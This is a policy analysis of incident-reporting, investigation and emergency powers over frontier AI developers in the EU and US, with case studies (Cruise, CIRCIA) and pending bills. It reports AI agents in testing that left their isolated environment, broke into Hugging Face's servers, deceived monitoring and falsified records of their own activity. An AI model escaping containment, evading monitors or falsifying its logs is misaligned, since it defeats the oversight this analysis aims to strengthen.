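In the EU, the AI Office's strongest powers apply to one company at a time. The Commission can request safeguards only after an evaluation has raised serious concern, and an evaluation of one company's model provides little evidence about another's. The Commission might still try to address a measure to several companies at once, because Article 93 refers to "providers" in the plural.

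Information requests are more promising. The Commission could ask every provider of a model with systemic risk whether its agents had entered outside systems since a given date. The risk of a fine for a misleading answer would give each company good reason to search properly. But the Commission couldn't use an information request to tell them all to take their agents offline.

Article 56 of the Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, also let the Commission set common rules for all providers through an implementing act if the AI Office found the code of practice inadequate. The office approved the code in August 2025. Even if the Commission could revisit that judgment after a series of incidents, the procedure would be too slow for a warning.

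The table leaves aside emergency powers that belong to a governor.

| Authority | Non-binding advisory to developers | Directive to all developers | Nearest substitute for a directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | Yes for cyberattacks, under an older law | No | None |
| New York's DFS office | The act doesn't mention one | No | A rule requiring every developer to report on the same problem |
| Illinois's agency and attorney general | The act doesn't mention one | No | Letters to each company |
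| AI Office, for models | Guidelines, but no specific power to warn | No | The same information request to every provider |
| EU authorities, for AI systems | Yes, through public information that protects users | No | Separate orders about each product |
| CISA | Yes, on cybersecurity | No; its directives bind federal civilian agencies | Pressure on companies that sell to those agencies |

CISA might be the most useful agency to refer an incident to, even though it has no role in the frontier AI laws. Cal OES may send an incident report to the federal government, and CISA could turn the technical parts into an alert for hospitals across the country. If federal agencies were running the same agent, CISA could probably order them to disconnect it. That order wouldn't bind the developer, but losing its federal customers would still affect it.

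An incident that a developer reports only in Europe could matter to American companies too. Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries once they have a confidentiality agreement. Arnold and Llerena cite this provision and recommend setting up such agreements for the United States and its close allies.

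### Letters, guidelines and sharing between companies

A regulator without the power to issue directives can write to companies instead. DFS regularly sends industry letters to the banks and insurers it supervises. In October 2024 it sent one explaining how they should deal with cybersecurity risks from AI, and stated that the letter imposed no new requirements. Banks and insurers still read such letters carefully, because they are examined by DFS and can be penalised under the binding cybersecurity regulation that the October letter interprets.

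A DFS letter to AI developers would carry less authority. The RAISE Act doesn't contain a security standard for the office to interpret, and the office can't inspect a developer to check whether it followed the advice. The office would know whom to contact, since large developers must register their contacts. DFS might have more influence by writing to the banks. If it told them to ask their AI suppliers about escaped agents before renewing a contract, the suppliers would soon start working on answers.

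Commission guidelines are also non-binding, but developers have a better reason to follow them. The AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity without saying exactly what that means for an agent in a test. The Commission could publish its view that an adequate test environment has no unmonitored route to the internet. A developer could disagree, and a court would have the final word. But the Commission can fine developers for negligence, which is much easier to show once a company has received an official description of the danger. Knowledge of the hazard also helped decide California's lead paint case, which was a public nuisance case, so even a non-binding letter can affect a later lawsuit.

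Developers can also warn each other. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025, the forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. Engineers at these companies can understand a technical warning immediately and may speak more freely to each other than to an agency that could pass their words to a prosecutor. Antitrust law shouldn't be a serious obstacle as long as the companies share only security information. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

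The forum can't replace a public authority, though. Its members choose what to share, and a company that has just lost control of its agents may not want its closest competitors to hear about it first. xAI and the leading Chinese developers weren't among the companies that signed in 2025. Hospitals and Hugging Face wouldn't receive the warnings either. There appears to be no public account of OpenAI using the forum to warn the other members between May and its announcement in July, but it may have done so privately.

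Public disclosure reached more people. A Google DeepMind employee described the breakouts as a wake-up call to harden training environments, according to The Next Web. Arnold and Llerena say some of the best questions about the Hugging Face incident came from public discussion among researchers outside government, including employees of OpenAI and its competitors. They want governments to have the power to inform the public and vulnerable companies where appropriate.

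### When a warning does harm

Attackers can learn how to exploit a weakness from a warning about it. CISA reduces this risk by adding a flaw to its catalog only when attackers are already exploiting it and defenders have a clear remedy. An AI authority would often have to decide whether to issue a warning when neither condition is met. If an agent has discovered a new way out of a common type of test environment, a public description might help malicious users and end up in the training data of later models. The authority could tell developers privately first and publish once they had closed the gap. Even the private warning can leave out the method. The invented notice, for example, lists the connections developers should look for but doesn't explain how the agent made them.

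Secrecy also leaves the people who might be attacked next, who far outnumber the developers, unable to protect themselves from a threat they haven't heard of. An AI agency wouldn't have considered Hugging Face a critical facility, so Hugging Face wouldn't have been on any confidential list.

Companies may fear for their reputations more than their security. A warning that names a developer before anyone has established the facts could drive away its customers, and there are so few frontier developers that readers may guess which one is meant even without a name. Aviation regulators routinely name the product because airlines have to know which aircraft to inspect. An AI notice about a shared practice usually wouldn't need to name a developer. If a particular model were dangerous, customers would need to know which one, and the authority should give the developer time to correct errors in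 the notice before publishing it, even if only a few hours.

Mistaken warnings can be expensive. In June 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration told Americans to avoid certain raw tomatoes during a salmonella outbreak. It lifted the warning in July, and investigators eventually concluded that peppers were a major source. Tomato growers, who had lost a large part of their market, sued for compensation. In *DiMare Fresh v. United States* (2015), a federal appeals court ruled that the warning had not taken their property, because it hadn't legally stopped anyone from selling or buying tomatoes. In *AGM-COS.MET* (2007), however, the EU's Court of Justice held that a member state could be liable for an official's statements if people would take them for the state's position. A Finnish official had publicly called an Italian company's vehicle lifts dangerous.

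AI authorities would probably make similar mistakes at first, because they would be acting on a few sentences from a developer that might not understand the incident either. They can limit the damage by matching their demands to the strength of the evidence. A three-day search of network records does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. An order to shut down every maintenance agent could interrupt services that people depend on, so it would require much stronger evidence or a much greater danger. The notice should also expire on a fixed date unless officials renew it, so that they have to review the new evidence before provisional advice becomes permanent.

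## Do stronger follow-up powers make reports better or worse?

Stronger follow-up powers can make reports better or worse. A company that expects a subpoena has reasons to write less. But a short first report can be accurate and still omit the worst fact, which may emerge only when somebody asks. Evidence from other industries suggests that companies report more when they expect both inspections and lenient treatment for what they disclose. The frontier AI laws keep reports confidential but mostly don't limit how officials can use them against the developer.

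### Why a developer might hold back

Suppose the hospital developer's engineers suspect on the first day that the agent found a password in an old script. Other hospitals could act on that guess immediately. But the developer's lawyers would probably delete it from the report, because it might be wrong and could later help prove that the company had been careless. They would also run the internal investigation themselves, to keep as much of it as possible privileged. The authority would get a short, accurate report that was of little use to it or to other hospitals.

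A developer can also decide that it has nothing to report. The state laws' reporting categories are vague enough that lawyers can often find a good-faith argument for not reporting. That argument becomes more attractive as the likely consequences of reporting become more serious.

It would be worse if developers stopped looking for incidents. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a law ties reporting to risk assessments but sets no minimum standard for them, a company can gain by skipping assessments or doing them badly. Anthropic's search of its old test logs reportedly led to formal questions from the AI Office, and another developer might conclude that not searching is safer.

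Arnold and Llerena recommend minimum requirements, and suggest letting companies anonymise and combine some reports so that they don't suffer for finding problems. They also note that most disclosure is voluntary, and that companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that don't. That is a reason to ask every developer the same questions, as the AI Office can, rather than to ask fewer questions.

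In the United States, keeping the receiving agency weak doesn't remove developers' fear of legal consequences. California's attorney general already has subpoena power under older law, and Cal OES can probably send him any incident report. A developer therefore faces much the same legal risk whether or not Cal OES can compel answers. That risk gives developers a reason to be cautious in what they report, and Cal OES has no way to make them say more.

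### What one paragraph leaves out

If SB 53 had clearly covered the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI might have met its duty with a report like this invented one:

> By 16 July 2026, agents we were testing had left their isolated environment and entered another company's servers. They used deceptive techniques to get around our monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The incident was associated with internal use.

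In July, Arnold and Llerena compiled questions that OpenAI had not yet fully answered, some of them from the AI researcher Stephen Casper. The questions concern how alarming the agents' behaviour was, how careful the company had been and whether the danger was over. The invented paragraph answers almost none of them. The table gives some of the questions, with what became public later.

| Question | What became public | Where it came from |
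|---|---|---|
| Did the models have weaker safeguards than public ones? | Yes; OpenAI had turned off the filters that block high-risk hacking | OpenAI |
| How did OpenAI detect the breach? | Its monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure | OpenAI |
| Did the agents try to hide what they were doing? | Some falsified records of their own activity | Outside investigators with access to the agents' records |
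| Had anything similar happened before? | OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to California's complaint | The attorney general's investigation |
| What safeguards would future tests have? | More isolated environments, less internet access and more monitoring | OpenAI |

OpenAI volunteered several of these answers, which helps the case against compulsion. But the full number of earlier incidents, probably the most damaging answer for the company, came out only after the attorney general investigated.

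### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, had much stronger powers over Cruise than any American agency has over an AI developer under the frontier AI laws. Cruise had to report the crash within one day and file an update on the tenth day. Its reports had to describe what happened before, during and after the crash. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2024), the agency could also inspect, investigate and require answers to specific questions, and each day of non-compliance counted as a separate violation.

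California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had a different source of power, the permits Cruise needed to operate. The DMV could suspend them immediately if it found that the cars were unsafe or that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

Cruise met both agencies on 3 October. Its staff planned to play a video that showed the dragging and wait for questions, without describing the dragging themselves. During the NHTSA meeting, the video failed before that part. NHTSA asked for a copy, and Cruise sent it that afternoon, shortly before filing its one-day report. Neither that report nor the ten-day report mentioned the dragging. Cruise first described it in a report on 3 November. NHTSA had already discovered the omission by watching the video it had requested, according to an agency statement in SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024).

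The DMV said the footage it saw on 3 October ended when the car first stopped. Bloomberg News reported that the DMV learned about the dragging from NHTSA. The DMV then asked Cruise for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. Cruise said it had shown DMV officials the full video several times, but the DMV stood by its account. Even if Cruise was right, its employees had not pointed out the dragging to the officials.

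The consequences came in stages:

- On 16 October, NHTSA opened a defect investigation. It relied on two crash reports from Cruise and two public reports of cars encroaching on pedestrians in crosswalks.
- On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits, finding in its *Order of Suspension* (2023) that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could ask for a hearing, but the suspension applied in the meantime. The DMV set no end date, as it explained in its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023).
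- Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and in November recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, as Chapman (2024), in *NHTSA*, recounts.
- In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It also accepted at least two years of extra reporting, with updates every 90 days on its operations, software changes, traffic violations and safety measures.
- In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, and prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years if it met their conditions.

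Cruise's two penalties came to $2 million, a small sum for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing its permits hurt the company much more, because it couldn't run its driverless service in San Francisco without them. The American frontier AI laws don't create a permit that an authority could suspend.

Cruise's first report to NHTSA wasn't candid, despite the agency's powers. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting press reports that their car had caused the first impact, and some employees thought they only had to describe the collision itself on NHTSA's form. A paralegal drafted the one-day report. He said he didn't know about the dragging, although more than 100 colleagues did. Cruise also tended to treat its regulators as adversaries, which fits the argument that strong powers make companies defensive.

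But with weaker powers, NHTSA might have had only the written reports. Cruise knew the agency could compel it to hand over the video, which may be why a request was enough. Enforcement also seems to have improved some of Cruise's older reports. The company reviewed all of them and added missing details to four, each about a low-speed crash without severe injuries. This is one company's experience, though, and nobody can count the omissions that regulators never discovered.

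Even without the power to punish, an AI authority could copy NHTSA by asking for the original records as well as a written account, and by specifying what the account must cover. Suppose the hospital developer's engineers had stopped the agent before anyone was hurt and then restarted it by mistake. The developer's six sentences would still be true, but they would leave this out. If a form had asked for every time the agent stopped and started, the omission would have been much harder to defend.

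### An incentive to answer before the subpoena

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) tries to combine compulsion with protection. Once its rules take effect, companies that run critical infrastructure will have to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* sets out what CISA can do if a report doesn't arrive:

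1. CISA's director has reason to believe, perhaps from a news story, that a company has failed to report an incident. The director can ask the company for information.
2. If the company hasn't given an adequate answer after 72 hours, the director can issue a subpoena. The director must make this decision personally and can't delegate it.
3. If the company doesn't comply, the director can refer the matter to the US Attorney General, who can ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. The court can punish continued refusal as contempt.

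How the government can use the information depends on when the company provides it. The U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government* bars federal, state and local authorities from using information obtained solely through a report to CISA to regulate the company or take enforcement action against it. The exception is an authority that expressly accepts CISA reports in place of reports made directly to it. The same protection covers an answer to CISA's first request, but not answers to a subpoena, which CISA can pass to the Attorney General or a regulator for an enforcement action or prosecution. A company that has missed its reporting deadline therefore has a strong reason to answer the first request within the 72 hours.

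CIRCIA also prevents courts and regulators from using the report, or drafts written solely to prepare it, as evidence. Filing the report doesn't waive legal privilege or trade secret protection. But anyone who could otherwise obtain the company's existing logs and emails still can, and a regulator that learns the same facts from another source can act on them. The government can also use reports to prosecute the attackers.

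CIRCIA would be only a partial model for AI. Its subpoena power is meant for companies that don't report, so it might not help with a report that contains every required item but omits the most important fact. NHTSA's power to ask specific questions is better suited to that problem.

CIRCIA also mainly protects victims. In the invented incident, the hospital resembles the companies CIRCIA is meant for, while the developer resembles Cruise because its own product caused the harm. A ban on using reports against the reporter is easier to justify for the hospital. If the ban also covered the developer, an attorney general would have to show that the evidence against the developer came from somewhere other than its report.

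Nobody knows yet whether the incentive works, because CISA's rule hasn't taken effect. CISA proposed it in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline for finishing it. The agency then missed a new target of September 2026, reported in Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). It sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October. The text wasn't public that month, according to the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*. The rule was still pending on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

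### Does protection from punishment increase reporting?

Aviation has the best-known scheme. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 because pilots distrusted an earlier version run by their regulator, the FAA. Pilots and others can report mistakes and hazards in confidence. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA can still find that it occurred but generally won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. The system has recently received roughly 100,000 reports a year, but that total alone doesn't show how many people would have reported without the protection.

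In 2001 Denmark required air traffic controllers to report near misses and made failure to report punishable. It also made the reports confidential and largely protected controllers from punishment for what they reported. The country's air traffic control company received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before, according to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). The protection probably contributed to such a large increase, but Denmark introduced the duty to report at the same time, so the figures can't show how much each change mattered.

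Both schemes mainly concern individuals. Short and Toffel studied companies in *Coerced Confessions* (2008), using records from a US Environmental Protection Agency programme that reduces penalties for companies that disclose their own violations. They found that facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced an inspection or other enforcement, and if the law gave them immunity for what they disclosed. The study is observational, so recently inspected facilities may have disclosed more simply because they had found more violations. Still, it is evidence against the idea that stronger enforcement always makes companies report less.

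Companies also hide incidents for reasons other than fear of investigators. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared cyberattacks that listed American companies disclosed with attacks they withheld but other people later revealed. Share prices fell by about 0.7% for the disclosed attacks and 3.6% for the withheld ones. The researchers concluded that managers tended to withhold the more severe attacks, though investors may also have been reacting to the concealment. Protection from regulators wouldn't remove companies' fear of losing investors or customers.

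Research on data-breach laws provides more evidence on the effects of notifying people than on whether immunity makes companies more candid. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, compared US states before and after they adopted such laws. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by about 6% on average. Notices can therefore help the people who receive them even if sending them harms the company.

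It is too early for a similar study of frontier AI reports. For now, the evidence favours giving an agency real power to investigate and having it treat companies that disclose early more leniently, but it doesn't show how lenient the agency should be.

The aviation scheme suggests which reports to protect. NASA's system excludes accidents and crimes from its protection, so a pilot can't use a report to escape responsibility for a crash. An AI authority could similarly protect reports of agents that escaped without hurting anyone, and keep its full powers for incidents like the one at the hospital.

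### Can the agency handle the answers?

A power to demand records is of little use to an agency that lacks the staff to review them. For example, CISA's proposed rule would cover 316,244 organisations, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*, and CIRCIA requires the agency to review each report immediately for signs of a continuing threat. Geller (2026), in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, described CISA as trying to rebuild its staff while it finished the rule.

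A better form can save some of that work. In November, CISA introduced a form with questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider, and a standard vocabulary for what the attackers did. Mascellino reports that CISA expects this to help it connect incidents that otherwise look unrelated. An AI agency could similarly ask which tools an agent had, which limits it got past and how the developer noticed the incident.

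Agencies that oversee AI will deal with far fewer companies, but each serious case could involve an enormous number of records. After the Hugging Face break-in, outside specialists needed days to study just a selection of the evidence. An emergency office without suitable staff might learn less from receiving all of it than from the answers to ten well-chosen questions. LawAI recommends that Cal OES and the attorney general get access to specialised expertise and work closely together.

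Arnold and Llerena suggest using outside auditors for some of the fact-finding. But LawAI notes that California's SB 53 doesn't protect outside evaluators from retaliation if they report a problem or take part in a government investigation. A small evaluation company that depends on two or three developers for its income might therefore prefer not to take part.

The agency also has to secure what it collects, especially any copy of a model's weights. CIRCIA requires CISA to meet at least the federal government's "moderate impact" security standard when it stores reports. It might be safer for investigators to examine the most sensitive AI material on the developer's premises, as auditors may have to in Illinois, but they would then depend more on the developer for access.

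### Which protections do the AI laws contain?

The frontier AI laws give a company that reports promptly much less protection than CIRCIA does. The table compares the protections for a developer's incident report.

| Protection | CIRCIA | State frontier AI laws | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the report out of public records | Yes | Yes | Officials must respect confidentiality |
| Bars regulators from using the report against the company | Yes, with exceptions | None apparent | None apparent, though filing isn't an admission of wrongdoing |
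| Keeps the report out of evidence in court | Yes | None apparent | None apparent |
| Sets a security standard for storing reports | Yes, "moderate impact" or higher | No comparable technical standard apparent | A general duty of adequate cybersecurity |

The state laws do protect some employees, who could correct a misleading report. According to LawAI, any employee of a developer in California can tell the authorities if they have reasonable cause to believe the company has failed to report a critical safety incident. Contractors don't have the same protection. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for a large developer, but the employee can also sue.

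New York's DFS office could try to fill some of the gaps by rule. If it required reports of harmless escapes, it could say that it would normally not share those reports. But it can't promise that the attorney general won't investigate. Such a binding promise would probably need new legislation.

It would be even harder for Illinois, because a developer there must send its first account to the attorney general, who may later sue it. The developer often writes that account before it understands what happened.

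## What would pending laws and legal challenges change?

Three bills in Congress would let the US Commerce Department halt a dangerous frontier model. No state frontier AI law gives any authority that power. None of the bills had become law by early December 2026. In California, OpenAI has asked legislators to widen SB 53, but they don't appear to have done so. The state laws could also lose some of their effect, because the federal government might override them and because they contain clauses that could let developers report to federal authorities instead.

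### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI had announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in two days earlier. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan has since revised the bill and that Obernolte hasn't formally joined the new version. It calls the bill the least prescriptive of the three because the bill contains no binding federal safety standards. The July text gives more detail on what would happen after an incident, but the revision may have changed parts of it.

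Under the bill's July text, developers would report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. They would have 72 hours to do so, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive the reports. If the bill had been law, the 15 attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August could have received the report itself.

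They might also have had it much earlier. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a critical safety incident to include any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified, and the agents' unauthorised internet access in late May might have too. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so OpenAI could have argued that an agent can reach the internet without escaping anyone's control.

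The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) doesn't mention any power for the under secretary to subpoena records or inspect a developer. The under secretary could set the format of reports by regulation, and might be able to use that power to require more detail than the states do. Independent verification organisations, which are private bodies licensed by the under secretary, would do most of the investigating. Every very large developer would have to hire one and let it see unredacted records at any time. A developer is very large if, over the previous three years, it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

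If the hospital developer were that large, its verifier could ask for the agent's logs on the day of the incident. A developer with yearly revenue of $600 million wouldn't have a verifier.

A verifier may be reluctant to criticise the developer that hired it. The bill tries to counter this by requiring the under secretary to revoke the verifier's licence if a model it has verified turns out not to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The verifier can keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't carry out. This would give verifiers a good reason to put their concerns in writing, and an investigator could later ask what the developer had done about them.

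The bill's strongest power is the emergency order, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

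An order could apply to the engineers who were running the hospital agent, whereas an EU withdrawal might only stop the developer's customers from using it. But catastrophic risk has almost the same meaning as in the state laws, so two injuries alone wouldn't justify an order. The Secretary would need evidence of a much larger risk, for example that many hospitals depended on the same agent and it could fail in all of them at once.

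This would also be the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. It would be hard to combine with a separate bill from Representative Ted Lieu. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Lieu's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in some emergencies.

After the Hugging Face incident, another of the original sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Such rules could give the regulator a standard for judging whether a developer's test environment was good enough.

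### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would test the models. If a regulator could withdraw this approval after an incident, it could have the leverage that California's DMV had over Cruise. Hashim and colleagues report that the bill includes a power to block dangerous models but don't say whether it covers models already in use. Requiring approval for release wouldn't in itself have prevented the July break-in, because OpenAI was testing its agents internally.

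In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) called for a law requiring independent monitors within AI companies who would evaluate and report risks.

The SAFE AI Act would go further by putting government evaluators inside the companies. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft in early December. It is the only bipartisan bill of the three, though Maloy is its only Republican backer so far. The bill would require incident reporting and create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

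The evaluators would test models before the developer used them internally or released them. After the hospital incident, they could start work immediately on a model they already knew, while the EU's AI Office might still be looking for independent experts. But the evaluators might become too friendly with the engineers they worked beside every day.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would give the hospital and the two patients a clearer basis for suing. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". If CAISI could impose such a requirement quickly on every developer, that power would be closer to an airworthiness directive than anything in the state laws.

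Most of the draft bill's measures would start only 18 months after it passed, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those measures would begin around September 2028. The power to issue emergency halting orders would start almost immediately, so for more than a year the Secretary could stop a model without having evaluators in place to advise whether it was dangerous.

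| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Introduced in July, since revised | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who would receive incident reports | Commerce under secretary and participating state attorneys general (July text) | Probably the new Commerce regulator | Probably the new Commerce regulator |
| Who would examine the developer | Licensed private verifiers | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
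| Could the government halt a model? | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk (July text) | Yes, at least before release | Yes, including by emergency order |
| Would stronger state laws survive? | Yes, in the revised version | Yes | Yes |

In their comparison of the bills, Hashim and colleagues don't mention a power to warn other companies or the public. All three bills will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first, which is very unlikely. Their sponsors can reintroduce them. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, expects a national law in the first part of 2027, according to The Next Web.

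The White House's SI Force has told frontier developers, without waiting for Congress, to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach to releases. If developers comply, outside auditors may be working at these companies before the hospital incident happens, though it isn't clear that they would have to investigate it.

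### What OpenAI asked California to change

On 21 August, a month after disclosing the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It was the first major AI developer to do so, according to The Next Web. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training or evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. It defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

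SB 53's reporting duty already applies to unreleased frontier models, although the request seems to assume that the law doesn't reach models in development. The obstacle in the Hugging Face case was the reporting threshold. OpenAI's definition would help with that because it doesn't require an injury, but only if legislators also made incidents that meet the definition reportable.

It would still leave gaps. The package uploads and wiki edits in California's complaint, for example, didn't necessarily expose any confidential information. If the hospital agent had shut down the scheduling system without injuring anyone or opening a patient's file, that might not count either.

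Others had asked for more. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. Arnold and Llerena wanted agencies to have investigative powers. The accounts of OpenAI's request don't mention subpoenas, inspections or orders to fix a model. If legislators had granted it in full, Cal OES might have learned about more incidents but still couldn't have forced developers to provide details. The attorney general would have gained more, because failure to monitor could have become a new violation to sue over.

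California's constitution generally bars the Legislature from passing ordinary bills after 31 August in an even-numbered year, and legislators must publish the final text 72 hours before they vote. Legislators therefore had about a week after OpenAI's post to write an amendment. The Next Web reported that Politico doubted there was enough time. No amendment of this kind appears to have passed. A new Legislature convenes on 7 December, so the change will now require a new bill.

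### Would OpenAI gain from stricter rules?

OpenAI says it wants to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry". It also says its improvements have taken a lot of engineering work and computing power and delayed its research. A company that has already made such improvements would be at less of a disadvantage if its competitors had to make them too.

More regulation could create a "moat" around established companies, according to Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which specialises in AI control systems. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that smaller developers would have to pay for staff, monitoring technology and review committees. OpenAI made the same argument a year earlier, when it opposed stricter state rules. It told Governor Newsom that large companies could absorb the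 costs but early-stage teams often couldn't.

The argument is weaker for SB 53 than for most regulation. The law covers only companies that train frontier models, so a start-up that builds on another company's model has no monitoring duties under it. Many of the law's duties also apply only to large developers. Companies that have just begun to train frontier models are the most likely to suffer, and legislators could protect them by limiting the new duties to large developers. Kimura himself accepts that the safeguards may be necessary even if they help OpenAI.

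Companies also have a commercial reason to want common rules, apart from keeping competitors out. A company that pauses its tests to fix a weakness falls behind one that doesn't. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web doubted that xAI would ever slow down voluntarily. Nathan Calvin of Encode was amused by OpenAI's account of its past support for SB 53, but he welcomed the specific request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers.

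### Could Washington override the state laws?

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order created a Justice Department task force to bring the cases and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. It also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the California and New York laws could be prime targets of the order.

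An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court to strike it down or Congress to override it. The Justice Department doesn't appear to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act. If it sued, it could argue that the state law interferes with interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it rejected such a challenge to a California law that affected pork from other states.

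A developer could also argue that the reporting duty violates its freedom of speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California probably couldn't make social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. A duty to report incidents should be easier to defend, because the reports mostly contain facts. The deception category is more open to challenge, because a developer has to explain why its model demonstrates increased catastrophic risk, which is partly a matter of opinion.

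If SB 53 were defeated entirely, California's attorney general would still have the older laws he is using against OpenAI, but the state would lose the incident reports.

Congress could do more damage to state laws, and in the summer it seemed ready to. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a larger draft, the Great American AI Act. Roll Call (2026) reported in June that the draft would have blocked state laws specifically regulating AI model development, for three years, and that Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thought the draft contained the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but was harmful overall because it preempted state laws.

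The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for incident reporting, audits and transparency about catastrophic risk. The sponsors' summary listed all three state laws as targets, though a state could have argued that its existing law wasn't new. Without those laws, Cal OES, New York's DFS office and the Illinois agency would have stopped receiving reports. New York would have lost the most, because its office could no longer have made rules requiring information after an incident. The bill preserved laws that apply to everyone, so California could still have sued OpenAI for deception or public nuisance.

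None of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws. That could change during negotiations, especially if supporters need more Republican votes.

### If developers report to Washington instead

If Congress passes a reporting law and leaves the state laws in place, a developer could have to report the same incident to the Commerce Department and three states. The federal-equivalence clauses can avoid this duplication by letting a developer follow a designated federal standard instead of the state's.

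The July FRONTIER Act would probably be strict enough for California because it defines incidents more broadly and sets a shorter deadline. CISA's pending CIRCIA rule would be a poor fit because it covers cyber incidents at critical infrastructure companies, which would leave out many AI incidents. If California or New York designated a guidance document, a developer that chose to follow it and then failed to would violate state law, so the state could enforce the guidance even if no federal agency could.

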